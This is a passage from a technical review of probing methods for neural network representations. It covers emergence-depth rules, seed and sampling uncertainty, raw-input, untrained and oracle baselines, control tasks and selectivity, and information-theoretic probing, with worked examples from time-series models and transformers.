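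Accessibility for frequency and seasonal dependence took more layers to approach its maximum. For frequency, Chronos-2 reached 95% of its maximum accessibility only at layer 10 of 12 (0.83 of its depth). For seasonal dependence, the 3-layer TTM-R2 reached 95% only at its last layer. Even at the chosen layer, accessibility for frequency stayed well below 1 in every model, so the frequency error curves level off far above the error floor.

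Time-MoE started low but caught up with the other models. Its accessibility for the autoregressive coefficient rose by 0.72 after the first layer. For six parameters, it reached the other models' range within the first quarter of its depth, but for frequency and seasonal dependence, it took about half its depth to reach 95% of its maximum.

TimesFM 3's curve for the relaxation rate stays between 0.81 and 0.82 through all 20 layers, while the other models reach 0.97 to 0.99. A flat curve below those of other models suggests that the limit arises before the first probed layer. The cause may again be the straight-line subtraction that removed steep slopes from this model's input, since a decaying curve has a strong overall slope.

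No curve in the study fell by more than 0.051 after its maximum, so none has a pronounced late rise in error. The largest fall was Moirai's on seasonal dependence.

### Late rises in two other networks

Besides the probes for rows, columns and boxes, Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted 729 probes to their Sudoku transformer to predict whether a digit is a candidate for a cell (whether the rules still allow it there). These probes had almost no error in the middle layers, but at layer 8, the last layer, their error rose sharply and their AUC fell. A wrong offset cannot fully explain this rise, because changing a probe's offset doesn't change its AUC.

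The network still had the information at layer 8. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, and the probes for those three facts still had almost no error at that layer. A readout that first computed each fact and then combined the results would recover the candidates, so the increase in error at layer 8 came mainly from the linearity gap.

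To judge the size of an error in this study, we need to know how the researchers averaged it. A third set of probes predicted which digit a cell contains, as nine probabilities, and settled at a mean squared error of about 0.03. A uniform guess gives each digit a probability of 1/9, so its squared errors add up to 8/9, or 0.89, and average 8/81, or 0.099. The probes would seem to remove 97% of the error when compared with the sum, and about 70% when compared with the average.

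The probes' accuracy shows which baseline applies. They predicted the right digit about 80% of the time. When a probe predicts the wrong digit, it assigns the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the squared errors sum to at least $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. With 20% of cells wrong, the summed error would be at least 0.1. A reported error of 0.03 must therefore be an average over the nine digits, and 0.099 is the right baseline. *A sudoku-solving transformer represents the board by substructure, not by cell*, an earlier forum post about the same model, confirms this and gives a best value of 0.032.

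The candidate probes need a different baseline. According to the post, a digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases when the clues end, so always predicting 0.4 would give an error of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

The second case is harder to interpret. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) compared Molmo2-ER, a 36-layer model that takes images and text, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a version further trained to control a robot. At each layer they trained a probe to predict how far each pixel's surface is from the camera, using another model's estimates as the target. The score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the target. Before scoring, they shifted and rescaled each image's predictions to fit the targets, so this score also excludes errors of offset and scale.

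From layer 28 to layer 35, the last, the original model's score rose from 0.712 to 0.752, while the robot version's fell from 0.629 to 0.506 and its root mean squared error rose from 0.318 to 0.385. To find the cause, Hackett and colleagues removed the outputs of the feed-forward modules in the last three layers and trained a new probe. The robot version's score at the last layer rose to 0.584, recovering more than half of the drop. Removing attention outputs helped less, and neither change made much difference in the original model.

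Hackett and colleagues conclude that these modules interfere with the distance signal. The experiment identifies the modules as a cause, but it does not show whether the intact last layer still contains the information. The robot version scored 0.576 at layer 32, just before the removed outputs, so removing them may only restore roughly what was there before. The score would recover whether the modules had overwritten the information or made it harder to read.

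The robot version's score also dipped earlier, from 0.652 at layer 5 to 0.523 at layer 11, slightly more than the late fall, and was back at 0.644 by layer 20. The probe reads all the image positions, and because the image comes first in the sequence, they cannot receive information from the text. The information the probe recovered by layer 20 must therefore have been present at layer 11, in a form the probe could read less well. The late fall is harder to interpret because there are no later layers where the score could recover.

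The probes in this study were also large nonlinear networks with 41.8 million coefficients, trained and tested on only 400 video frames with a single random seed, so fitting error could explain some of the movement in the curve. The late fall is more convincing than its size alone would suggest, because the score drops at each of the seven steps from layer 28 to layer 35 and a linear probe shows a similar decline.

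### Emergence depth depends on the rule

Researchers often summarise a curve by the layer at which a parameter "emerges", but they define emergence very differently. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) counts a probe as successful once its accuracy exceeds chance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) takes the first layer with accuracy of at least 0.6 on a task where guessing gives 0.5, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) requires accuracy at or near 100%.

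Suppose the R² of a probe at layers 1 to 8 is 0.20, 0.62, 0.74, 0.80, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.76. Similar rules applied to this one curve place emergence anywhere from the first layer to nowhere:

| Rule | R² required | Emergence layer |
|---|---|---|
| Better than guessing the mean | above 0 | 1 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.6 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 95% of the last layer | 0.722 | 3 |
| 90% of the gain over the first layer | 0.83 | 5 |
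| 95% of the best layer | 0.855 | 6 |
| Best layer | 0.90 | 7 |
| Near-perfect | 0.99 | none |

Using the last layer as the reference makes emergence look earlier whenever the curve deteriorates near the output. Yang and colleagues use 95% of the maximum for the parameters, but 95% of the last layer's value for identifying which law produced a series. By the last-layer rule, random walks emerge latest of the thirteen laws, at 0.39 of the network's depth on average. The choice probably matters little in their data, where the curves hardly decline, but the two sets of depths still measure slightly different things.

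The choice of score matters too. In the best model for the autoregressive coefficient, $D$ reaches 0.976, which corresponds to an error of 9% of the variance if offset and scale are right. At 95% of that $D$, the error is 18%, so by this rule the coefficient has emerged while its error is still twice its error at the best layer.

The rule based on gain comes from *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026). A fixed threshold cannot locate an onset if the first layer already exceeds it, and a percentage of the maximum has much the same problem when the first layer starts high. If R² rises from 0.93 to 0.97, the first layer already reaches 95% of the maximum, even if all the improvement comes in the last layers. The gain rule locates that improvement, but it depends on the highest observed R², which may be partly noise, and its result means little if the total gain is no larger than the noise.

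### Uncertainty across series and seeds

Sampling noise can largely determine which layer scores best. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy in judging physical plausibility peaks at layer 5, with 70.1%. Layer 0 scored 69.8%, and the reported spreads were 1.3 and 3.5 percentage points, so the two layers are indistinguishable. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) handles this better by reporting the range of layers within about one standard error of the peak. For one of its five targets, that range covers nearly the whole network, so the paper makes no claim about depth from that peak.

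Separate error bars at each layer can also overstate the uncertainty about a curve's shape. The layers are normally tested on the same series, so an unusually noisy sample raises the whole curve. Suppose the squared errors at two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across 1,000 test series and a correlation of 0.95. Each mean then has a standard error of 0.0095. The standard error of their difference would be 0.013 if the layers were treated as independent, but it is 0.003 when the errors are subtracted series by series. A real difference of 0.01 would be clear only in the second analysis.

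This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of test series. Yang and colleagues' standard errors, with a median of 0.0005 and a maximum of 0.0034, also describe sampling variation. A researcher can include the variation from fitting the probe by generating several new datasets and repeating the whole procedure on each, including the choice of penalty. With synthetic series, this requires little more than computing time.

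Claims about an architecture, rather than one trained network, also require several networks trained from different random seeds. If the error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average over five seeds has a standard error of at least 0.022, however many series the researcher tests. If a public forecasting model has only one released version, the conclusions apply only to that version.

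*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which combines the two sources of variation by repeatedly drawing seeds and test examples at random with replacement and recalculating the result. To compare two layers, a researcher uses the same draws for both and records the difference in error each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives an approximate confidence interval, though it will be rough with only a handful of seeds.

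The same repetitions can be used to estimate an interval for emergence depth, by applying the chosen rule to each resampled curve. The estimate will vary little if the curve is steep. In the eight-layer example, however, the R² values at layers 5 and 6 are on opposite sides of the threshold (95% of the best layer's R²) and each is only 0.015 away from it, so a little noise would be enough to change the emergence layer.

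## Baselines that show what the trained network adds

A parameter with a low probe error may be just as easy to read from the input, or from the same network before training. To find out, a researcher fits the same kind of probe to something other than the trained network's hidden states and compares the errors. Four baselines cover most of the alternatives:

| Baseline | What the probe reads | Question |
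|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The series itself | Was the parameter linearly accessible from the start? |
| Hand-built features | Simple statistics, such as variances or spectral power | Could a few lines of ordinary code make it equally accessible? |
| Untrained network | Hidden states of the same architecture with its initial random weights | Did training matter, or is the architecture enough? |
| Oracle | Features that contain the parameter itself | Can the probing code recover a parameter that is plainly there? |

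Running the baselines in this order makes sense because the first two need no network. The oracle takes only minutes, so it is worth rerunning whenever the probing code changes. Every baseline needs the same series and data splits, with its ridge penalty chosen separately, because a poorly fitted baseline makes the network look better than it is.

### The input as layer 0

The simplest way to report the raw-input baseline is to plot it as the first point of the curve. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu et al., 2023) does this for 12-layer transformers trained on regression problems. Each input sequence consisted of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ was a linear function of $\Phi(x_i)$ plus noise. $\Phi$ was a small neural network with fixed random weights, shared by all sequences, while the coefficients of the linear function varied between sequences. A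 good strategy is therefore to compute $\Phi(x_i)$ first and then do linear regression on the result.

Guo and colleagues fitted least-squares probes at each layer for $\Phi(x_i)$ and for the prediction of a ridge regression on $\Phi$. They generated 2,560 sequences, kept 256 for testing, and used $x_i$ itself in place of the hidden state at layer 0. The error for $\Phi(x_i)$ fell through the lower layers and rose through the upper ones. The error for the ridge prediction fell through all the layers, as it should if the network computes $\Phi$ first and does the regression afterwards.

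The layer-0 point was especially informative in a harder version of the task, where each sequence used one of three possible functions $\Phi$. Probes for all three had similar errors in the lower layers. In the upper layers, the probe for the function in use had the lowest error, and by the last layer the errors for the other two had risen to the level of the raw input. This baseline is needed to see that the unused functions were no easier to read from the last layer than from the raw input.

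Each $x_i$ and its $y_i$ occupy separate positions, but in this control Guo and colleagues use $x_i$ as layer 0 for both. The network initially holds only $y_i$ at the second position, so the first step of the curve there does not start from layer 1's actual input.

The probe as defined also has no constant term. The inputs average zero, so its predictions from the raw input average zero too. But the outputs of $\Phi$ are positive on average, because its last nonlinear step shrinks negative values almost to zero. For a single unit of this kind, the best linear readout of the input has an error of 49% of the unit's mean square without a constant and 18% with one. Hidden states can supply a constant, so part of an apparent drop in error after layer 0 could come from the probe gaining one.

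### Preserved access and new access

Yang and colleagues fitted linear controls to the input for all their parameters. The table lists the controls' scores beside the range of hidden-state scores across the nine models, at the layers chosen on validation data. All scores are on the accessibility scale, where 1 matches the correlation of the posterior mean.

| Parameter | Raw input | "Matched" input | Hidden states |
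|---|---|---|---|
| Trend slope | 1.00 | not applicable | 0.985–0.997 |
| Relaxation rate | 0.83–0.84 | 0.99 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Growth rate | 0.83 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Oscillation frequency | 0.00–0.01 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.44–0.76 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Damping rate | −0.01–0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Seasonal dependence | −0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.65–0.94 |
| Pulse width | −0.01–0.01 | −0.01–0.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
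| Seven parameters of the joint laws | −0.02–0.02 | −0.01–0.01 | 0.61–1.00 |

For trend slope, a regression on the raw series already reaches the reference, because the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the values. All nine networks scored slightly below this regression, so their high scores show only that a linear probe can still recover the slope from their activations.

Keeping a parameter linearly readable can still require the network to move information between positions, because the raw-input probe reads the whole series while the hidden-state probe reads only a few positions. For Time-MoE, a regression on the raw values at the six probed time steps would score only about 0.46 on the narrow range of slopes, mostly by using the level of the series. Time-MoE's hidden states at the same steps scored 0.995, so the network must have brought in information about the slope from the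 rest of the series. A raw-input baseline restricted to the probed positions can measure this contribution.

By contrast, linear readouts of the raw series are at chance for the autoregressive coefficient, the damping rate and the pulse width, while readouts of the hidden states score between 0.91 and 1.00. The nonlinear part of the calculation must therefore happen between the series and the probed layer. This comparison does not show that the information is absent from the input or that only the network can compute it, as Yang and colleagues note for the joint laws.

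The second control, which the appendix calls "matched", scores 0.65 to 0.72 for oscillation frequency, far above the raw control on the same data. The raw-input probe can already compute any linear function of the series, so the matched control must depend on the series nonlinearly.

On frequency, the matched control scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. Five of the nine models scored below that range, and only Chronos-2 and the two TimesFM models scored above it. Most of the networks add little or nothing compared with the matched control, although a comparison with the raw control alone would suggest that all nine make frequency accessible.

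Differences in the data may partly explain why the matched control does well on this parameter but scores about zero for the frequencies in the joint laws. The single oscillations have a fixed amplitude and noise level, and many show less than one cycle, so simple properties such as the overall spread of the values are informative about frequency. The series with two tones vary in scale and always contain at least two cycles of each tone.

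The matched control also matters for the relaxation and growth rates. In the main text, Yang and colleagues group these two rates with trend slope as parameters whose raw-input controls are near the ceiling. But in the appendix, their raw scores are only about 0.83, while their matched scores are close to 1. TimesFM 3 scores 0.82 for the relaxation rate, about the same as a linear regression on the raw series.

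### Hand-built features

A linear probe on the raw input cannot multiply two values, so it is a weak baseline for any parameter that depends on products. A stronger baseline uses hand-built features that include those products. For an autoregressive coefficient, these might be the average product of neighbouring values and the average square, and for a frequency, the power in each band of the spectrum. The strongest baseline of this kind is the standard estimator of the parameter, such as the frequency with the most power. If hidden states do no better than these features, the network may still have learned something useful, but its low probe error is not evidence that it computes anything beyond the standard calculation.

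*Aionoscope* includes several feature sets of this kind. Its 34 targets are the parameters of 13 components, such as trends, waves, noise and pulses, which it mixes one, two or three at a time. MantisV2, which has only 4.2 million weights, had the highest average R² of the 37 pretrained systems, 0.689 over all targets and mixtures. A probe on simple statistics calculated over windows of the series averaged between 0.274 and 0.525, depending on the length of the series.

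Chronos-2 (0.365) and TimesFM (0.381) fall inside that range. These results don't show whether the models beat the hand-built features, because the task changes with the length of the series. *Aionoscope* runs each model at its preferred length but the hand-built features at five fixed lengths between 128 and 16,384 steps.

The systems that convert a series into an image and pass it to a vision model use 5,000 steps, one of the five lengths, so they can be compared directly with the windowed statistics at that length. The statistics scored 0.455, compared with 0.419 for TiConvNext and 0.174 for TiViT, both of which have over 600 million weights. The vision systems were much better at detecting which components were present, with an average AUC of about 0.98 compared with 0.87 for the statistics, but they made the parameters of those components harder to read.

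### How random layers lower the error

Even without training, a network's nonlinear layers can make a parameter linearly accessible.

Take the earlier three-layer example without its noise, so that the input $x$ is standard normal, the target is $x^2$ and a linear probe on $x$ has an error of 2. Now pass $x$ through a layer of units that each compute $\max(0, wx)$ with a random weight $w$. A unit with a positive weight responds only to positive inputs, and a unit with a negative weight responds only to negative ones. As long as the layer has at least one of each, which for ten units is over 99% likely, a linear probe can combine them into $|x|$. The best linear prediction of $x^2$ from $|x|$ has

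$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x^2, |x|)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(|x|)\operatorname{Var}(x^2)} = \frac{2/\pi}{(1 - 2/\pi)\cdot 2} \approx 0.88,$$

so the error drops from 2 to about 0.25 without any training. With random constants added inside the units, the probe could fit the curve more closely still.

A random layer can expose an autoregressive coefficient in much the same way. For example, a unit might compute $\max(0, w_1 x_{t-1} + w_2 x_t)$ on a series with coefficient $\phi$ and normally distributed values with variance 1. The sum inside has variance $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\phi$, and the unit's average output is proportional to the square root of that variance. With both weights equal to 1, the average output is 0.64 for $\phi = 0.3$ and 0.78 for $\phi = 0.9$. The output at any single position is very noisy, but transformers use the same weights at every position, so averaging the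 hidden states over positions removes much of the noise and allows a rough estimate of $\phi$.

*Aionoscope* includes a random linear projection of the series as a baseline, but it cannot replace an untrained network because it lacks the nonlinearity the comparison requires.

For a fair comparison, the untrained network should have the same preprocessing, positions and layers as the trained one, with weights drawn by the method that initialized the trained network. Repeating the baseline with several random draws of the weights shows how much it varies. Using enough training series keeps differences in fitting error from distorting the comparison.

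### A trained network and its untrained copies

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran the raw-input and untrained baselines on the same task. They trained 10-layer transformers to read off one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$ below 1,000, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, the correct output is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

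In base 16, the digit of 255 in position 1 is 15, because 255 divided by 16 is 15 with a remainder, and 15 is less than 16. Three networks with different random seeds answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly on average.

A network could follow the formula by computing the power $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Darade and Thorat fitted least-squares probes for each of these quantities at each layer and position, and measured R² by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest). They then regressed the same quantities on the three numbers $N$, $B$ and $D$, and repeated all the probes on the networks with their initial weights.

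| Quantity | Raw $N$, $B$, $D$ | Best layer of trained network | Largest share of gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, $B^D$ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Quotient, $N/B^D$, exact or rounded down | 0.50 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Answer | 0.33 | 0.94 | 89% |

Going by the first two columns, the network makes every step of the calculation much more accessible than it was in the input. The last column shows how much of this was due to training. If $R^2_{\text{trained}}$ and $R^2_{\text{untrained}}$ are the scores at the same layer and position, the share is

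$$\frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{untrained}}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{trained}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

The parameter's variance cancels, so the share is simply the percentage by which training reduces the probe's error.

For the answer, the trained R² was 0.94 and the share was 89%, so the untrained networks scored about 0.45 at the same place, and training made a large difference. The largest share for the quotients was 33%, at layer 6. If the trained R² there was close to its best value of 0.96, the untrained networks scored about 0.94. A high probe score for the quotient is therefore very weak evidence that the network learned to divide.

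The result for the power is harder to interpret. Training removed 98% of the error and the trained R² rounds to 1.00, so the untrained R² was already roughly 0.75 or more, three times the raw-input score.

This share is less reliable when the untrained network already does well, because the gap in its denominator is small. For the quotients, its confidence interval was 15% to 55%, based on only three networks. The 33% is also the largest value across all layers, so it is a generous estimate. Darade and Thorat set negative shares to zero, which hides the places where training made a quantity less accessible. There were some such places, since the average change in R² ranged from −0.08 to 0.75 before this step.

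The formula also treats an R² of 1 as attainable. That is correct for this task, since $N$, $B$ and $D$ determine every quantity exactly, but wrong for noisy series. In the trend example, the highest possible R² on the narrow range of slopes is 0.85. If an untrained network scored 0.80 and a trained one 0.84, the formula would give a share of 20%, although training had removed 80% of the removable error. Replacing the 1 in the denominator on the left with the highest possible R² corrects this.

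Darade and Thorat attribute the high untrained scores to the architecture, the tokenization, and the structure of the data. Tokenization explains part of the large difference from the raw-input baseline. The baseline regression treats each of $N$, $B$ and $D$ as a number, so its prediction can only change linearly with each. The network receives every digit as a separate symbol with its own random vector, and a linear probe on those vectors can assign any value to each digit. A regression with one yes-or-no feature per digit would be a fairer input baseline.

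The structure of the data probably matters even more for the power $B^D$. Each network's probing data contained only ten bases, which allow at most 58 combinations of base and digit position, while the hidden states have 384 entries. If the random layers give each combination a somewhat different hidden state, a probe can learn the value of $B^D$ for each one separately, like a lookup table. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because it splits the examples at random, so the same combinations appear in both parts with different values of $N$. Testing the probe on combinations left out of its training data would show whether it can do more than look values up.

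### Oracle features and the probing code

A high probe error may also come from a mistake in the code, such as pairing hidden states with the wrong series. An oracle baseline tests for this by giving the probe features that include the correct answer. *Aionoscope* uses as features the values of all active parameters and markers for which components and parameters are present. The average R² was 0.999, so the code pairs series with the right targets, handles missing parameters correctly and can copy a value it is given.

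The oracle's 0.999 does not show what a good model could achieve, because the oracle does not have to extract anything from a noisy series. The gap between it and MantisV2's 0.689 therefore includes uncertainty that no model could remove. No one calculated the error floor for these mixtures, so finding out how much of the gap a better model could close would require posterior means, or at least good estimators for each parameter.

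Probes that pass the oracle test can still fit poorly on harder features. On series of 16,384 steps, the average R² in *Aionoscope* was −142.8 for the raw series reduced to 512 values and −219.7 for spectral power. Ordinary overfitting cannot explain these scores. When each series has one component, about 4,700 of the 65,536 training series contain any given component. With that many series, the formula for fitting error gives an R² of about −0.12 for least squares on 512 useless features.

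The more likely cause is how the probes are trained. *Aionoscope* trains them by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps and leaves every target in its original units. Frequencies can exceed 200 hertz, while pulse widths range from 0.01 to 0.06 seconds. If the widths are uniformly distributed, their variance is about 0.0002, and a typical error of 1 second gives an R² of about −4,800. If the other 33 targets all scored zero, this one target would bring the mean R² to about −141.

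The large negative scores therefore indicate a problem with the probe and are almost no evidence about the features. Spectral power detected components well, with an AUC of 0.80 at the same length. The probes on pretrained models are trained the same way, so their scores may also be lower than least squares would give. Standardising each target and fitting by ridge regression would remove the problem.

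The oracle did not reveal this problem with the probe because its features are in the same units as the targets, so the probe only has to learn a coefficient of 1 for each. A stricter oracle adds the parameter to real hidden states, along a random direction and at a small scale. If the probe fails to recover the parameter from these modified states, a high error on the original hidden states does not show that the parameter is linearly inaccessible.

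## Separating what is encoded from what the probe learns

A flexible enough probe can compute a parameter by itself. If a layer passes a series through unchanged, a probe that is a large neural network with plenty of training data can still learn the standard formula for the autoregressive coefficient and come close to the error floor. Any layer that preserved the series would give the same result, so the recoverability curve would be low and flat whatever the probed network had learned.

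Most researchers use linear probes to limit what the probe itself can learn, but even a linear probe can learn a good deal on its own. Controls provide a further check by measuring how well the probe does without help from the network. Some scores also account for the probe size or amount of data needed to reach a given error.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own ability with a task that the network could not have learned. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying the word from the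 hidden state and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

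The 1,000-unit probe is more accurate than the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control tags. Its high accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its ability to memorise and left its accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, slightly lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

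Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that probes use a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

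The rise in selectivity from the first layer to the second comes entirely from the drop in control accuracy, from 71.2% to 65.2%. A layer that merely discarded information about word identity would also become more selective, so the rise doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Plotting the real and control scores separately is safer than plotting only their difference.

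### Shuffled targets and new series

Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur. A probe that has memorised the random tag for "dog" gets it right whenever "dog" appears in the test data. But a freshly generated series almost never appears twice, so if each series has its own random target, no probe can predict the targets of new series. A huge neural network and a small linear probe would both have a held-out R² of about zero, or less if they overfit. Subtracting that score from the probe's score on the real parameter changes very little, so the difference does not show how much of the real score comes from what the probe learned rather than what was encoded.

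Shuffled targets are still a good way to find mistakes. A clearly positive held-out score means information about the test targets has leaked into the fitting, for example because near-copies of the same series are in both the training and test data. To detect such copies, the researcher has to give all windows from one recording the same random target. If each window has its own target, seeing one does not help the probe predict the next, so the control does not detect the leak. The training error on shuffled targets also shows how many arbitrary values the probe can fit.

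A probe can memorise a parameter's values when there are only a few of them. Hewitt and Liang's control-task design would work almost unchanged in Darade and Thorat's digit task, where the power $B^D$ depends on a few recurring combinations of base and digit position. The researcher would assign a random number to each combination and train the same probe to predict it. A low error would mean that the probe can memorise arbitrary values, so it could predict the real powers even if the network had not computed them.

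### Shuffled controls in two recent studies

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Each prompt describes a cycle of 16 nodes, and the network has to report which node lies a given number of steps from the start. At every layer, the researchers trained one linear classifier to identify each node along the way and another to predict shuffled labels. Selectivity is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's, and they count a node as decodable at layers where selectivity is at least 0.5.

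The classifiers for shuffled labels never exceeded an accuracy of 0.19, and chance is 1/16, or about 0.06. The selectivity threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of between 0.56 and 0.69 on the real labels. Each prompt has a new random cycle, so a probe gains little by memorising. Selectivity here is therefore roughly accuracy above chance, and does not measure the probe's flexibility as it did for Hewitt and Liang. An untrained network is a better test of whether the probe could follow the cycle by itself, and in an untrained looped model the same kind of probe stayed within 0.008 of chance.

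Yang and colleagues also trained control probes on random and permuted labels. The largest correlation between a control probe's predictions and its own held-out labels was 0.14, or 2% of the variance. That is small next to the real scores, but larger than expected if the controls used the study's full test sets. With 32,770 series, chance correlations are typically around 0.006. A correlation of 0.14 would be unremarkable with a few hundred series.

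The control probes' predictions also correlated with the true parameter, at up to 0.29, which Yang and colleagues report as a separate check for leakage. This correlation can arise without a leak, because a probe fitted to random labels still outputs some function of the hidden state. If the hidden states vary mainly along a few directions and one of them varies with the parameter, that function can correlate with the parameter by chance.

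### A control function of similar difficulty

For new series, a stronger control uses a different function of the input, one that is about as hard to compute as the real target but that the network has no reason to compute. The autoregressive coefficient is a convenient example. If every series has 256 steps, mean zero and variance one, estimating the coefficient mostly comes down to computing

$$c(x) = \sum_{t=2}^{256} x_t\,x_{t-1}.$$

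To build the control, the researcher picks one random reordering $\pi$ of the time steps and a random sign $s_t$ for each step, and uses both for all series:

$$k(x) = \sum_{t=2}^{256} s_{\pi(t)}\,s_{\pi(t-1)}\;x_{\pi(t)}\,x_{\pi(t-1)}.$$

The network still receives the original series, and only the probe's target changes. Both $c(x)$ and the control are sums of 255 products, and neither changes when the whole series changes sign, so for sign-symmetric data a linear probe on the raw values scores zero on both. The input also determines both exactly, so $c(x)$ matches the control better than the coefficient itself, which cannot be estimated from the input without error. Comparing neighbouring values should help a model forecast, but there is no reason to expect that multiplying this arbitrary set of pairs would.

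If a probe recovers both sums equally well, its success with $c(x)$ is not evidence that the network singled out the dependence between neighbours. If it recovers only $c(x)$, something in the network has made that sum more accessible than similar ones. The cause could be the architecture rather than the training, and probing an untrained copy of the network would test this.

The two sums are equally hard only for series without autocorrelation. A researcher can check whether they are equally hard by training a flexible probe for each sum on the raw series, where the two errors should be similar. Repeating the control with several reorderings also helps, since any one of them may be unusually easy.

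### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against restricting probes at all. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The expected log loss of any probe is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information and the best probe gives the tightest one. The same reasoning applies to squared error, where a stronger probe comes closer to the error floor plus the information loss. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call Hewitt and Liang's choice between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned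 the task "a false dichotomy".

They also object to using selectivity to choose a probe. A lookup table that returns each word's tag is the best solution to the control task, so maximising selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for doing it.

This argument is right about whether information is present, but it implies that a curve of probe error across depth would show almost nothing. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, a language model, never gives two different inputs the same hidden state, so its hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same would be true of an untrained network with this property. The data processing inequality implies that the error of a perfect probe reading each layer's whole state would never fall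 with depth. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and not about the representations, and they recommend that researchers work on defining ease of extraction.

Their experiments suggest that perfect probes are unattainable in practice anyway. In eleven languages, they compared BERT's hidden states with fixed vectors that depend only on the word. Each hidden state determines its word, so the hidden states must contain at least as much information as the fixed vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the one with the best validation score. The estimate for BERT was still lower than the estimate for one set of fixed vectors in six languages. In Turkish, the gap was 0.13 bits, where the total uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.03 bits. Differences in information cannot explain these results, so even these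 strong probes were partly measuring how easy it is to learn from a limited sample.

As a control, Hewitt and Liang randomise the targets, while Pimentel and colleagues replace the representation. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is randomised. The two sides disagree more about which probe to use, and that choice depends on the claim. A researcher should use the strongest probe available to argue that a parameter is present at a layer, but a linear probe to argue that it is linearly accessible, because linearity is part of that claim.

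### Usable information

The usable information that Xu and colleagues defined is one precise version of ease of extraction. For a hidden state $H$, a parameter $\theta$ and a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to \theta) = L_{\mathcal{V}}(\varnothing) - L_{\mathcal{V}}(H),$$

where the two terms are the family's lowest expected losses without and with the hidden state. An ordinary recoverability curve already shows usable information for one family, linear regressions. Repeating the measurement with quadratic functions and small neural networks would give several values at each layer. The definition uses the best predictor in each family, not one fitted to a finite sample, so it excludes fitting error.

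*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures the usable information that a representation adds to another variable. With the raw series as that variable, a researcher can fit one linear probe to the series alone and another to the series and hidden state together. The drop in error from the first probe to the second measures what the layer adds. For trend slope, this drop would be close to zero, since a linear probe on the raw series already comes close to the error floor.

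### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate a probe by how much data it needs as well as by its final accuracy. They imagine two people who both have the hidden states. Only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In their online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predicted probabilities to compress the next block. If the probe gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Both retrain the probe after each block, and the blocks roughly double in size until the sender has transmitted everything. If the probe learns quickly, most of the labels take few bits to send. The total code length is closely related to the area under the probe's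 learning curve.

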